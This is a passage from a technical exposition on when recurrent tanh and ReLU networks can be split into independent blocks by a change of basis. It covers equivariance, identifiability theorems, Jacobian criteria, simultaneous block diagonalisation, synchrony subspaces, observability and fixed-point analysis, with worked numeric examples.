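The classification rules out symmetries that rotate continuously. A rotation can increase gradually from zero, but the signed permutations of n units form a finite set, so a gradual change that starts at the identity matrix cannot reach any other member. Positive scaling does allow gradual change, but repeating a scaling makes some coordinates grow without limit, which repeated rotation never does. Pacini and colleagues conclude that a network that is exactly equivariant to rotations and has nonlinear elementwise activations can only be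 invariant to them. Such a network can recognise an object at any angle but cannot produce an outline that turns with the object. They restrict the theorem to exact equivariance and note that some discretised models appear to remain approximately equivariant.

### Activations that act on several units together

An activation that acts on a whole vector can commute with matrices that mix its entries. The length-based function f(v) = c(‖v‖)v from the previous section commutes with every rotation and reflection. Pacini and colleagues list norm, squashing, gated and tensor-product activations as examples that their theorem does not cover. Designers of equivariant networks sometimes use these activations, although they require more computation than elementwise ones.

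ModReLU, an intermediate case, is an activation for complex-valued units. It keeps the angle, or phase, of a complex number z and changes its size from |z| to max(0, |z| + β), where β is an offset. With β = -0.5, the number 1 becomes 0.5, i becomes 0.5i, and 0.3 becomes 0. Multiplying a unit by a complex number of size 1 changes only its phase, so the result is the same whether this is done before or after modReLU. Each complex unit is a pair of real coordinates, and changing its phase rotates the pair. A modReLU network therefore allows a separate rotation within each pair, which a tanh network does not.

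modReLU still doesn't allow a change of basis that mixes different complex units. The additivity proof also works with complex numbers, and modReLU is not additive. With β = -0.5, it maps 1 + 1 to 1.5, but applying it to each 1 separately and adding the results gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The allowed changes are multiplying each unit by a phase and, if all units have the same β, reordering them. These changes can rotate the coordinates of a 2×2 block that already occupies one complex unit, but they cannot reveal a block that is spread over several units.

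Elelimy and colleagues state that if f commutes with every invertible matrix whose columns have length 1, including complex matrices, then a dense recurrent network with activation f is equivalent to one with a complex diagonal recurrent matrix. They state this for any recurrent matrix W, but their proof uses n independent eigenvectors and so needs W to be diagonalisable. They guess that only linear functions meet the commutation requirement.

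If W is symmetric, its eigenvectors can be chosen to be perpendicular and of length 1, so f only has to commute with orthonormal matrices (rotations and reflections). The paper then gives a theorem meant to describe all such functions. As printed, the theorem gives them the form f(v) = θ(v)ᵀg(‖v‖), where g returns an arbitrary vector and θ(v) is an orthonormal matrix that sends v to (‖v‖², 0, …, 0).

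This formula cannot be right, because an orthonormal matrix preserves length and the vector the matrix is supposed to produce has length ‖v‖² instead of ‖v‖. Changing the exponent would not repair the theorem, because its proof also assumes that θ(Av) = θ(v)Aᵀ for every orthonormal A. This equation fails when A is a reflection that fixes v, since it becomes θ(v) = θ(v)Aᵀ, which would make A the identity matrix.

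The functions f that commute with all orthonormal matrices are exactly those of the form f(v) = c(‖v‖)v, where c(‖v‖) is a scalar. To see why f must have this form, let A be the orthonormal matrix that leaves a non-zero vector v unchanged and reverses every direction perpendicular to it. Then f(v) = f(Av) = Af(v), so f(v) has no perpendicular part and must be a multiple of v. The multiple depends only on the length of v, because f also commutes with the rotations that carry v to any other vector of the same length.

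The same form confirms the guess about the general proposition. In two dimensions, let P have the columns (1, 0) and (cos α, sin α). P maps the vector (r, r), of length √2·r, to a vector whose length can be anything between 0 and 2r, depending on α. If f commutes with P, then c has the same value at both lengths. This holds for every r and α, so c is constant and f is linear. The same calculation applies to any two coordinates of a larger network.

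Elelimy and colleagues call their finding a negative result for two reasons. They doubt that anyone would prefer a length-based activation to a linear recurrence, and the restriction to symmetric matrices is severe, because such matrices have only real eigenvalues. To see how often complex eigenvalues occur, they trained a standard recurrent network with three hidden units to predict the next observation in a process with three states. Over 30 runs, its recurrent matrix had a pair of complex eigenvalues after more than three quarters of the updates. A diagonal nonlinear network can still be useful. The nonlinear version of the paper's architecture is not equivalent to a dense network, yet it performed as well as the linear version or better.

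### Networks with the same input-output behavior

The commutation proof shows that a change of basis cannot turn a dense tanh network into a block-diagonal one. Albertini and Sontag also prove that, for almost all networks in a large class, any tanh network that produces the same outputs has weights related to the original's by a change of basis.

Their networks have the form h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + U x(t)) and y(t) = C h(t), with no bias, and start from the zero state. The model can also let each unit carry over a fixed multiple of its previous value, which the standard form leaves out. The activation must be odd and infinitely differentiable, with a non-zero slope at 0, infinitely many non-zero derivatives there and a slope that approaches 0 for large inputs. Tanh meets all these conditions. The weights must satisfy three more:

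- Every unit has a non-zero weight to at least one output.
- Every unit has a non-zero input weight, and no two rows of U are equal or exact opposites.
- The columns of U, WU, W²U and so on together span the whole state space, a property that control theorists call controllability.

Weights that break one of these conditions must satisfy particular polynomial equations, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution meet all three with probability 1.

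For two networks in this class with the same activation, the theorem states that they produce the same outputs for every input sequence if and only if they have the same number of units and there is a signed permutation T with

W₂ = T⁻¹W₁T, U₂ = T⁻¹U₁, C₂ = C₁T.

Most of the proof uses only the first time step. From the zero state, an input x produces the output Cφ(Ux), a weighted sum of terms φ(Uᵢx), one for each row Uᵢ of U. Albertini and Sontag show that these terms are linearly independent when no row is zero and no two rows are equal or opposite. If two networks give the same output for every x, their terms must therefore match one by one, up to sign. This pairs each unit of one network with a unit of the other and determines T without using the recurrent matrix. Comparing outputs on longer input sequences then shows that W₂ must equal T⁻¹W₁T. Controllability ensures that this comparison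 covers every direction of the state space.

The independence of the terms depends on the nonlinearity. In a linear network, the first output is CUx, which stays the same if U and C change in a way that preserves their product. More generally, a linear system's behavior determines its smallest realisation only up to any invertible change of basis. With one input, one output and n states, this realisation has n² + 2n weights, but 2n numbers are enough to describe its behavior. For 128 states, there are 16,640 weights, and 256 numbers describe the behavior. In a tanh network of the same size, the behavior determines all 16,640 weights, up to the order and signs of the units.

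The two-unit example meets the conditions if U = (1, 2)ᵀ and C = (1, 2). Its linear version has an exact diagonal counterpart with recurrent weights 0.5 and 1.5, input weights 1.5 and -0.5, and readout weights 3 and -1. If both networks use tanh, start at zero and receive a single input of 1, the original produces tanh(1) + 2 tanh(2), which is about 2.690, and the diagonal one produces 3 tanh(1.5) + tanh(0.5), about 3.178. They differ after one step, although their linear versions agree at every step. Albertini and Sontag also observe that, in their setting, if two nonlinear networks have the same behavior, their linear versions do too.

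Unlike this comparison, the theorem covers every possible choice of weights for the diagonal network. A signed permutation reorders the entries of W and changes some signs, so it cannot create or remove a zero. Within the class, a dense tanh network behaves the same as a block-diagonal one only if reordering its units makes W block-diagonal. If W has no zeros, no block-diagonal network in the class can reproduce the dense network's outputs.

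### Where the uniqueness theorem stops

Redundant units are the most important exception. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) call two units in a feedforward network clones if they have the same incoming weights and bias. For any activation function, clones have the same value, so their outgoing weights affect the network's output only through their sum, which one can divide between them in infinitely many ways.

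In a recurrent network, clones can hide blocks completely. Take four tanh units with the matrix

W = [[0.3, 0.2, 0.4, -0.4], [0.3, 0.2, 0.4, -0.4], [0.7, -0.7, 0.5, 0.3], [0.7, -0.7, 0.5, 0.3]],

and let units 1 and 2 share one input weight and units 3 and 4 another. From the first step on, units 1 and 2 are equal and so are units 3 and 4, whatever the starting state. The weights 0.4 and -0.4 then cancel, as do 0.7 and -0.7. The first pair behaves like a single tanh unit with recurrent weight 0.5 and the second like one with weight 0.8, and neither affects the other. Yet W has no zeros, and no reordering reveals the two parts. This network falls outside the class because U has equal rows.

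Exact clones have probability zero under random weights, but an overparameterised network may have more units than its task needs, and training may leave some of them dependent on each other. *Parameter symmetries determine representational geometry in overparameterized nonlinear networks* traces the known ways of changing a network's parameters without changing its function to three operations on its internal representation: addition, duplication and scaling. It also derives bounds that show when two networks with the same function can have arbitrarily dissimilar representations. A dense W is therefore strong evidence against hidden blocks only if the network has no redundant units.

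The theorem also leaves out biases. Treating a bias as the weight from an extra input that is always 1 does not bring it under the theorem, which compares networks over all values of every input. Results for feedforward networks suggest that adding biases still does not allow changes of basis that mix units. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) proves that the function of a feedforward tanh network with biases determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips, provided that the network has no redundant parts. Running a recurrent network for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to running a feedforward network with repeated weights, so a similar result for recurrent networks with biases is plausible. The theorem also assumes a zero starting state, but a second paper by Albertini and Sontag extends the uniqueness result to arbitrary starting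 states for networks that are observable, a condition that the next section explains.

The theorem also requires both networks to have the same activation. Since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) - 1, where σ is the logistic sigmoid, every tanh network can be rewritten as a sigmoid network with biases. If we write each unit's value h as 2s - 1, the new values s follow a sigmoid network with the recurrent matrix 4W. No signed permutation relates W to 4W, so the theorem does not extend to this pair, although the two matrices have zeros in the same places. If any activation were allowed, one could choose P⁻¹φ(P·) from the previous section, and any change of basis would be possible.

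The theorem requires exact agreement on every input sequence. Requiring agreement on fewer inputs, such as a finite training set, can only increase the number of networks that qualify, as Vlačić and Bölcskei note for the feedforward case. A block-diagonal network may therefore closely match a dense one on a particular task, but experiments on trained networks are needed to test whether it does.

### ReLU networks

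ReLU has a corner at zero and is not odd, so the theorem does not cover it. The commutation proof shows that permutations and positive scaling always preserve a ReLU network's behavior, but not that every pair of ReLU networks with the same behavior is related by such changes.

Some pairs are not. Any number x equals ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x), so two ReLU units with opposite inputs can carry one linear variable. A linear network with n units and matrices W, U and C therefore has an exact copy made of 2n ReLU units, with the recurrent matrix

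[[W, -W], [-W, W]],

the input matrix U stacked on -U, and the readout C followed by -C. At every step, the first n units minus the last n give the state of the linear network.

Applying this to the two-unit matrix W, and then to its diagonal form with P⁻¹U and CP as the input and readout matrices, gives two networks of four ReLU units each that produce the same outputs for every input. The first network's recurrent matrix has no zeros, while the second network splits into two independent pairs of units (1 and 3, 2 and 4). Reordering and positive scaling cannot turn a non-zero weight into zero, so they cannot convert the first network into the second. A dense ReLU network can therefore behave the same as a block-diagonal one of the same size even if no reordering of its units makes its recurrent matrix block-diagonal.

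The dense copy's matrix is also misleading about the dynamics. Its non-zero eigenvalues are 1 and 3, while the linear variables it carries change by factors of 0.5 and 1.5 per step. The eigenvalues are twice as large because they include the responses of both units in each pair, although at most one is active at any time.

These networks need exactly opposite weights, which random weights have with probability zero. A uniqueness theorem could still hold for almost all recurrent ReLU networks, with positive scaling in place of sign flips, but it would have to exclude these networks. Vlačić and Bölcskei's 2019 theorem does not show whether such a result holds, because it does not cover unbounded activations such as ReLU.

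Clipped ReLU, which also stops at an upper limit of 1, is bounded but has even more freedom. With ρ for this function, Vlačić and Bölcskei give the identity

ρ(x) = ½ρ(2x) + ½ρ(2x - 1).

For x between 0 and 0.5, the first term equals x. Between 0.5 and 1, the first term stays at 0.5 and the second adds the remaining x − 0.5. One unit can therefore be replaced by two that are not clones, since their biases differ. Repeating the replacement produces infinitely many networks that compute the same function, so for this activation, a network's behavior does not determine how many units it has.

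## When a nonlinear network splits exactly into independent parts

A network could split into independent parts even if it fails the condition φ(Pv) = Pφ(v). That condition ensures that the network keeps its form after a change of basis, but a split only requires each part to compute its next value from its own current value and the input. Each part can use any rule to do this, so it need not be a tanh or ReLU network itself. The network's Jacobians show whether it splits.

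### A criterion based on Jacobians

Suppose the coordinates z = P⁻¹h are split into two parts, z₁ and z₂. In these coordinates the Jacobian is P⁻¹DWP, which varies with the state because D does. If the next z₁ does not depend on z₂, the block that gives the effect of z₂ on the next z₁ is zero at every state. Likewise, the block that gives the effect of z₁ on the next z₂ is zero if the next z₂ does not depend on z₁.

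The converse is also true. If both blocks are zero at every state, then two states with the same z₁ but different z₂ have the same next z₁. Only z₂ changes along the straight line between them, so the derivative of the next z₁ along that line is zero, and the next z₁ stays constant. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but a ReLU network's update is continuous and piecewise linear, so a few such points on the line make no difference.

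The columns of P that belong to z₁ span a subspace V₁, and the others span a subspace V₂. These subspaces are complementary, meaning every state can be written in exactly one way as a vector in V₁ plus a vector in V₂. The network splits into these two parts if and only if every Jacobian DW maps each subspace into itself.

Arnau, Cortés López and colleagues (2026), in *Diagonalization of Nonlinear Functions in Finite-Dimensional Spaces and the Case of R^2*, prove the version for one-dimensional parts and any continuously differentiable map. Such a map splits completely in some linear basis if and only if each of its Jacobians is diagonalisable and they all commute with one another. Some nonlinear maps pass this test although they look thoroughly coupled. One of the paper's examples sends (x, y) to

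(2e^(y-x) - x + 2y, e^(y-x) - x + 2y).

In the basis (1, 1), (2, 1), it leaves the first coordinate s unchanged and replaces the second, t, by e^(-t).

The proof requires its straight line to stay inside the set of states being considered. Arnau and colleagues give a map, defined on the plane without its horizontal axis, that leaves the upper half unchanged and shifts the lower half sideways by 1. Its Jacobian is the identity everywhere, but a point's new horizontal position depends on its vertical one. Saturated tanh units can behave in nearly the same way. Suppose unit 1 receives input from unit 2 with a weight of 10, and unit 2 is close to either 0.9 or -0.9 in all recorded states. The slope of tanh at 9 and -9 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the Jacobians at these states show almost no influence of unit 2 on unit 1. But unit 1's next value is almost 1 when unit 2 is near 0.9 and almost -1 when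 unit 2 is near -0.9.

In the two-unit example, with slopes d₁ and d₂, the Jacobian in sum and difference coordinates is

[[0.25(d₁ + d₂), 0.75(d₁ - d₂)], [0.25(d₁ - d₂), 0.75(d₁ + d₂)]].

The coupling is proportional to the difference between the two slopes, so this basis works only where the slopes are equal. For maps of the plane, Arnau and colleagues also give a test that covers every linear basis. It uses the triple (J₁₂, J₁₁ - J₂₂, J₂₁) from the Jacobian J at each state. The map splits if and only if all these triples are multiples of one fixed triple (a, b, c) with b² + 4ac > 0. The fixed ratio keeps the eigenvectors the same at every state, and the inequality makes them real and distinct.

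No linear change of basis splits the two-unit tanh network, because its triples at two different states are not multiples of each other. The triple is (-0.5, 0, -0.5) at the zero state and (-0.280, -0.297, -0.428) at (0.8, 0), where the slopes are 0.559 and 0.856. The ReLU network does not split either, because its triple is (-0.5, 0, -0.5) when both units are active and (-0.5, 1, 0) when only unit 1 is.

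### Networks with an invertible recurrent matrix

The same conclusion holds for every dense tanh or ReLU network whose W is invertible, if all states are allowed. Let V be a subspace that every Jacobian DW maps into itself, and let Eᵢ be the diagonal matrix that keeps unit i and sets the others to zero.

Since W is invertible, the recurrent inputs Wh take every possible value as h varies. One can therefore change the input to unit i and leave all other inputs alone. With tanh, two such states can have slope matrices that differ only in entry i, and their difference is a multiple of Eᵢ. With ReLU, switching unit i on and leaving the rest unchanged gives a difference of exactly Eᵢ. Both Jacobians map V into itself, so their difference does too:

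EᵢWV ⊂ V for every unit i.

The matrices Eᵢ add up to the identity, so WV ⊂ V. An invertible matrix does not reduce the dimension of a subspace, and therefore WV = V. Putting V in place of WV above gives

EᵢV ⊂ V for every unit i.

Therefore, if V contains a vector with a non-zero i-th entry, it contains the whole axis of unit i. V is spanned by such axes, so it is a coordinate subspace.

A split requires two complementary subspaces, each spanned by the axes of one group of units, that W maps into themselves, so there are no weights between the groups. If W is invertible, the network splits in some linear basis exactly when W is block diagonal after reordering the units. The basis can still be changed within each block, but this reveals no further parts.

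This argument follows the state of one network instead of comparing the outputs of two, as the previous section's uniqueness theorem did. It therefore needs no conditions on the readout and also covers biases and ReLU. It rules out only splits by a linear change of basis.

With tanh, no hidden block is exact even in a tiny region around the origin, because each unit's slope can still vary separately in any region that contains a small ball of states. With ReLU, however, D is the identity while all units stay active, so every hidden block of W is then exact, as shown earlier.

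### Limited slopes and singular matrices

A trained network visits only some states, and its slopes may not vary independently. Suppose that W is invertible and that at least one of these states has a slope matrix D₀ without zeros. If V is a preserved subspace, D₀W maps V onto itself. For any other visited slope matrix D, the product

(DW)(D₀W)⁻¹ = DD₀⁻¹

then also maps V into itself. This matrix is diagonal, and its entries are the factors by which the slopes have changed. V must therefore be a sum of pieces, one for each group of units whose slopes always change by the same factor. Within such a group a piece can lie in any direction, so a hidden block can be exact there.

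In a network of three ReLU units, suppose units 1 and 2 have the recurrent matrix [[0.5, -0.25], [-0.25, 0.5]], with eigenvalues 0.25 and 0.75, and biases that keep them active. Unit 3 is not connected to them and switches on and off. The sum and difference of units 1 and 2 are then exact independent modes. Units 1 and 3 could not be combined in a block this way, because their slopes do not change together.

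When W is singular, an exact split can mix units even if the slopes vary freely. The step EᵢWV ⊂ V still holds. Let K be the coordinate subspace spanned by the axes of all units that have a non-zero entry in some vector in WV. Then V contains K, and W maps all of V into K in one step, including any directions in V that lie outside K.

The matrix W = [[1, 1], [0, 0]] gives an example. Unit 2 receives no recurrent input, so its value reflects only the latest external input. It drives unit 1, and W therefore has no coordinate blocks. But the sum a = h₁ + h₂ obeys

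a(t+1) = φ(a(t) + U₁x(t) + b₁) + φ(U₂x(t) + b₂),

which contains neither unit separately. The network splits exactly into a and h₂. The second part has no memory, and W having an eigenvalue of zero is what makes this possible.

The network of four tanh units with two pairs of clones from the previous section goes further. Take as new coordinates the recurrent inputs to the two pairs,

p = 0.3h₁ + 0.2h₂ + 0.4h₃ - 0.4h₄ and q = 0.7h₁ - 0.7h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.3h₄,

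together with the differences h₁ - h₂ and h₃ - h₄. Without external input, p becomes 0.5 tanh(p), q becomes 0.8 tanh(q), and both differences become zero. This is an exact split from every starting state, into four parts, in a network with a dense matrix. It depends on W being singular and on clones always having equal slopes.

### Finding common blocks by computer

To search for exact or approximate splits in a large network, one can run it, record the inputs to its units at N states, and compute the Jacobians J₁ = D₁W, …, J_N = D_NW. One then looks for a single matrix P that makes all the Jacobians block-diagonal with the same blocks. Diagonalising them separately does not help, because each generally has its own eigenvectors. The same procedure would apply to a linear model whose recurrent matrix changes with the input.

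*Failure of the simultaneous block diagonalization technique* (2021) notes that a common block form is not unique, since one can reorder the blocks or divide some of them further. The goal is the finest form, whose blocks cannot be divided. The paper reports that the technique fails for synchronisation in random networks, which is consistent with the fact that two matrices drawn at random almost never share an invariant subspace.

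*Algorithms for Simultaneous Block Triangularization and Block Diagonalization of Sets of Matrices* (Al-Dweik, Ghanam and colleagues, 2021) proves a criterion that turns the search for blocks into linear equations. The matrices have a common block form, possibly in complex coordinates, if and only if some matrix X commutes with all of them and has at least two different eigenvalues. If blocks exist, an X that multiplies each block by a different number meets both conditions. Conversely, if X commutes with every Jₖ and Xv = λv, then X(Jₖv) = Jₖ(Xv) = λ(Jₖv), so Jₖ maps eigenvectors of X to eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, or to zero. Each eigenvalue of X therefore gives one block. If X is not diagonalisable, generalised eigenvectors replace eigenvectors.

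The equations JₖX = XJₖ are linear in the n² entries of X. For a tanh network with an invertible W and freely varying slopes, they are easy to solve by hand. X must commute with every EᵢW, and therefore with their sum W. Then XEᵢW = EᵢWX = EᵢXW, and cancelling W gives XEᵢ = EᵢX, so X is diagonal. Since X also commutes with W, Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ - xⱼ) = 0, where xᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of X, so any two units with a nonzero weight between them must have the same entry. For a dense W, the only solutions are multiples of the identity, and the method correctly finds a single block.

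Real data contain rounding errors, and hidden structure may be only approximate. *Algorithm for Error-Controlled Simultaneous Block-Diagonalization of Matrices* (Maehara and Murota, 2009) gives a method for such cases. It draws a random symmetric matrix X that commutes with the given matrices and their transposes up to a tolerance ε, and uses the eigenvectors of X as the new basis. If λᵢ and λⱼ are two eigenvalues of X, the (i, j) entry of each transformed matrix has magnitude at most ε/|λᵢ - λⱼ|. With ε = 0, the method finds, with probability 1, the finest blocks that an orthogonal basis can reveal.

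In one example, Maehara and Murota took three 4×4 matrices whose finest blocks have sizes 1, 1 and 2, and added small random errors to the entries. Over 100 trials, the largest entry left outside the blocks averaged 0.022 with their new method, 0.037 with an earlier algorithm by Murota, Kanno and co-workers, with extensions by Maehara, and 0.021 with JADE, a standard method in signal processing. When they placed three copies of each matrix along the diagonal of a larger one, only the new method found the finest blocks. On matrices from a structural engineering problem, the earlier algorithm found the finest blocks in 14 of 20 runs and JADE in none.

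The tolerance needs care when applied to Jacobians. If the inputs to the two-unit tanh network never exceed 0.1 in size, the slopes lie between 0.99 and 1, and the coupling between the modes is below 0.0075. A method that ignores entries under 0.01 would report two separate modes. That describes those states well, but it doesn't show whether the modes stay separate at larger ones.

A method restricted to orthogonal bases can miss a split. It misses none when W is invertible and the slopes vary freely, because the preserved subspaces are then spanned by unit axes, which are perpendicular. But the network with two pairs of clones splits into parts that are not perpendicular. No orthogonal basis separates them, so the method would return a single block. Al-Dweik and colleagues remove the restriction by extending the approach to matrices X that are not symmetric.

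The size of the computation is another obstacle. For 128 units, X has 16,384 unknown entries, and the matrix that Maehara and Murota use to find it has about 268 million entries, which take up 2 gigabytes in double precision. For tanh networks with an invertible W, looking for zeros in W gives the exact answer much faster. The general method is therefore more useful for approximate blocks, singular matrices and restricted sets of states.

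### Invariant subspaces without decoupling

A tanh network that does not split can still have invariant subspaces. In the two-unit tanh network without external input, the lines h₁ = h₂ and h₁ = -h₂ are both invariant, as shown earlier. The first is invariant for every φ, including ReLU, because a state (a, a) gives both units the same input. The second is not invariant with ReLU, because the network then maps (1, -1) to (1.5, 0).

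The tanh modes still interact, because an invariant line restricts the update only at states on that line. Decoupling would also require states with the same sum mode, which lie on a line parallel to h₁ = -h₂, to still share a sum mode after the update. The earlier comparison of (0.4, 0.4) with (0.8, 0) shows that they do not. The Jacobian also differs between these states. On h₁ = h₂ the slopes are equal, so it maps (1, 1) to a multiple of itself, but at (0.8, 0) it maps (1, 1) to (0.280, 0.428).

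Arnau and colleagues give an example with the same two invariant lines, the map from (x, y) to (y², xy). In the coordinates s = (x + y)/2 and t = (x - y)/2, it becomes (s² - st, t² - st). If either s or t starts at zero, it stays at zero, but the product st couples them whenever both are nonzero. So having n independent invariant lines in n dimensions guarantees a complete split for a linear map but not for a nonlinear one.

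A network with a bias can decouple without any of its parts forming an invariant subspace. Suppose two tanh units have no connections between them and each has a bias of 1. A state on the first axis, where h₂ = 0, moves to h₂ = 0.76 and so leaves the axis. States on the second axis likewise leave it. All states on one axis still move to a single line parallel to it, so the units are independent. In a decoupled network, every part forms an invariant subspace only when the update maps zero to zero.

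### Groups of units that stay equal

The line h₁ = h₂ is an example of a synchrony subspace, a much-studied object in the theory of coupled-cell networks. A coupled-cell network consists of dynamical units, or cells, and a wiring diagram that specifies which cells influence which others and which of these influences are of the same kind. A synchrony subspace is a set of states in which certain cells have equal values, and which is invariant for every system with the given wiring. *Synchrony and Anti-Synchrony for Difference-Coupled Vector Fields on Graph Network Systems* (2018) credits Stewart, Golubitsky and Pivato with the central idea, which also explains synchrony that does not come from any symmetry of the network.

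A colouring assigns the same colour to cells with equal values. For networks with one kind of cell and one kind of connection, *Reduced Lattices of Synchrony Subspaces and their Indices* (2020) defines a colouring as balanced if any two cells of the same colour receive the same number of inputs from each colour. A colouring gives an invariant subspace for every system with this wiring if and only if it is balanced.

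For the recurrent networks here, the natural version uses the total weight instead of the number of inputs. If two units of the same colour receive the same total weight from each colour and have the same input weights and bias, their inputs are equal whenever units of the same colour have equal values. Any elementwise φ then keeps the two units' values equal. In the two-unit example, both units can have the same colour because each receives a total weight of 1 - 0.5 = 0.5. Conversely, tanh returns equal values only for equal inputs. So in a tanh network without external input or bias, the set of states in which units of the same colour have equal values is invariant only if W maps it into itself.

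The line h₁ = -h₂ is an example of anti-synchrony, which also requires φ to be odd. *Synchrony and Anti-Synchrony* notes that more subspaces can be invariant when they only need to be invariant for a smaller set of systems. Restricting φ to odd functions narrows the set in this way.

On a synchrony subspace, the network behaves like a smaller one with one unit per colour. *Networks with asymmetric inputs* (2017) attributes the general theorem to Golubitsky and colleagues, who call the smaller network the quotient network. The quotient network is one unit with recurrent weight 0.5 in the two-unit example, and the pair of separate units described earlier in the network with two pairs of clones.

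A quotient can split even if W is invertible. For example, we can replace the second row of the clone network's matrix with (0.1, 0.4, -0.2, 0.2) and the fourth with (0.3, -0.3, 0.2, 0.6). The totals for each colour stay the same, so the states with h₁ = h₂ and h₃ = h₄ still form an invariant plane, on which the two pairs run independently. But the matrix is now invertible and has no zeros, so by the earlier proof, no change of basis splits the network for all states. Away from the plane, the pairs interact.

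Algorithms can check a network for such structure. *The realization of admissible graphs for coupled vector fields* (2022) describes one that searches for synchrony subspaces using the eigenvectors of the connection matrix, and *Computation of Balanced Equivalence Relations and their Lattice* (2012) covers how to list all balanced colourings of a network. But weights drawn from a continuous distribution almost never have exactly equal totals, so one would expect approximate synchrony at best in a trained network, unless its design ties weights together.

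### Modes that the output cannot reveal

Coordinate subspaces also determine whether a network's states can be distinguished by its outputs. A network is *observable* if, for any two different starting states, at least one input sequence leads to different outputs. In a linear network, two starting states give the same outputs for every input sequence if their difference lies in an invariant subspace of W on which the readout C is zero. A linear network is therefore observable if and only if no such subspace contains a nonzero vector.

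Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the corresponding criterion for nonlinear networks. As in the uniqueness theorem, no row of U may be zero, and no two rows may be equal or opposite. They also assume that shifted and stretched copies of φ are linearly independent, apart from copies that match up to sign. Tanh has this property, but ReLU does not, because ReLU(2x) = 2ReLU(x). Under these assumptions, the network is observable if and only if

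- no non-zero vector v satisfies both Wv = 0 and Cv = 0, and
- no non-zero coordinate subspace is both invariant under W and mapped to zero by C.

The first condition holds whenever W is invertible. The second replaces the largest invariant subspace of linear theory with the largest invariant coordinate subspace.

The proof extends the first-step argument of the uniqueness theorem to arbitrary starting states. The output after one step is Cφ(Wh + Ux), where the starting state h sets the shift of each copy of φ. Two states can therefore give the same output for every x only if they give the same recurrent input to every unit that C connects to the output. Applying the argument one step earlier extends this condition to the units that drive those units, and so on backwards. Albertini and Sontag note that coordinate subspaces are exactly the subspaces that every Eᵢ maps into itself, so their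 criterion uses the same two invariances, under W and under each Eᵢ, as the result on Jacobians.

In the two-unit example, let C = (1, 1), so that the output is twice the sum mode. The linear network's output never depends on its difference mode. With tanh and U = (1, 2)ᵀ, the network is observable, since W is invertible and both entries of C are nonzero. The states (0, 0) and (0.5, -0.5) both initially give an output of 0. After a single input of 1, the outputs are 1.726 and 1.790, while the linear network gives 3 in both cases. Without the input, both states would keep giving 0, because the line h₁ = -h₂ is invariant.

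The assumption about the rows of U is also necessary. With U = (1, 1)ᵀ, swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so the states (0.5, -0.5) and (-0.5, 0.5) give the same outputs for every input. For the assumption about φ, Albertini and Sontag give a counterexample with φ(x) = x², recurrent weights 2 and 1, input weights 1 and 2, and C = (-4, 1). If h₂ = 4h₁ at the start, this holds at every step, so the output is always zero.

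### Tracing influence back from the output

A procedure from Albertini and Sontag finds the largest invariant coordinate subspace that the readout matrix C maps to zero. It starts by listing the units that have a non-zero weight in C. It then adds every unit that has a non-zero weight to a listed unit, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. The axes of the unlisted units span the subspace.

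Take the three-unit network with

W = [[0.6, 0, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5, 0.8], [-0.2, 0, 0.4]] and C = (1, 0, 0).

The list starts with unit 1. The first row of W has non-zero entries in columns 1 and 3, so unit 3 joins the list. The third row also has its non-zero entries in columns 1 and 3, so the list is complete. Unit 2 is not on it, and the axis of unit 2 is the subspace in question. Listing unit 2 first turns W into

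[[0.5, 0.3, 0.8], [0, 0.6, 0.7], [0, -0.2, 0.4]].

This matrix is block-triangular. Units 1 and 3 drive unit 2, but unit 2 affects neither them nor the output, so deleting it leaves the output unchanged.

In the linear version, a change of basis also removes the one-way influence. Without input, the combination h₂ - h₁ + h₃ halves at every step, whatever the state of units 1 and 3, so the linear network splits completely into this combination and the pair of units 1 and 3. This is impossible with tanh because W is invertible, so a split would need two groups of units with no weights between them, and unit 2 receives weights of 0.3 and 0.8 from the other two. An exact change of basis can achieve at most the block-triangular form.

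One can find all structure of this kind from the pattern of zeros in W, without computing eigenvectors. Units that influence each other in both directions, directly or through other units, belong to the same diagonal block of the finest triangular form. Two groups are decoupled if no weights connect them in either direction. For an invertible W with freely varying slopes, no linear change of basis yields a finer exact structure.

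Hidden blocks can reappear if some units are linear. In *Observability of discrete-time recurrent neural networks coupled with linear systems*, Albertini and Dai Pra study networks in which k of the n units apply φ and the rest update linearly, with weights in both directions between the two groups. The part of the state that cannot be recovered from the output involves two subspaces, one for each group. The nonlinear group's subspace must be a coordinate subspace, while the linear group's can have any orientation. Each must be invariant under its own group's weights, and the weights between the groups must map each into the other. This condition reduces to the linear criterion when k = 0 and to the criterion for tanh networks when k = n.

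## Blocks near fixed points

The modes of a linear network stay independent because the same matrix acts at every step. In a tanh network the Jacobian DW changes with the state, but it hardly changes while the state stays close to one point. The natural point to choose is a *fixed point*, a state h* with

h* = φ(Wh* + Ux + b)

for a constant input x. A network that starts there stays there, and one that starts nearby has a small deviation δ(t) = h(t) - h*. To first order, this deviation follows

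δ(t+1) ≈ D*W δ(t),

where D* is the slope matrix at h*. Write J for the product D*W. A change of basis that makes J block-diagonal works for every step, as in a linear network, until the deviation becomes too large. Deviations shrink along an eigenvector of J if its eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, and grow if the magnitude is above 1. If all deviations shrink, the fixed point is stable. If some shrink and others grow, it is a saddle.

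### Local modes of the two-unit network

Without input or bias, the two-unit tanh network has three fixed points. At the origin, tanh has slope 1 for both units, so the Jacobian J equals W, and W's blocks describe the nearby dynamics to first order. W has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5, so the origin is a saddle.

The difference mode grows until tanh limits it, and the state then settles at (0.859, -0.859) or at the opposite point, (-0.859, 0.859), where 0.859 is the positive solution of a = tanh(1.5a). Since the slope of tanh is 1 - tanh², both slopes at these points are 1 - 0.859², or about 0.263, and J is 0.263W. Scaling W doesn't change its eigenvectors, so J has the same sum and difference modes. Their eigenvalues fall to 0.131 and 0.394, so both modes decay near these points, even though the difference mode would grow under W alone.

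A bias can put a fixed point at any state whose entries lie strictly between -1 and 1. One picks h* and sets b = artanh(h*) - Wh*. For h* = (0, 0.894) this gives the bias (0.447, 0.549). The slopes are then 1 and 0.2, and

J = [[1, -0.5], [-0.1, 0.2]].

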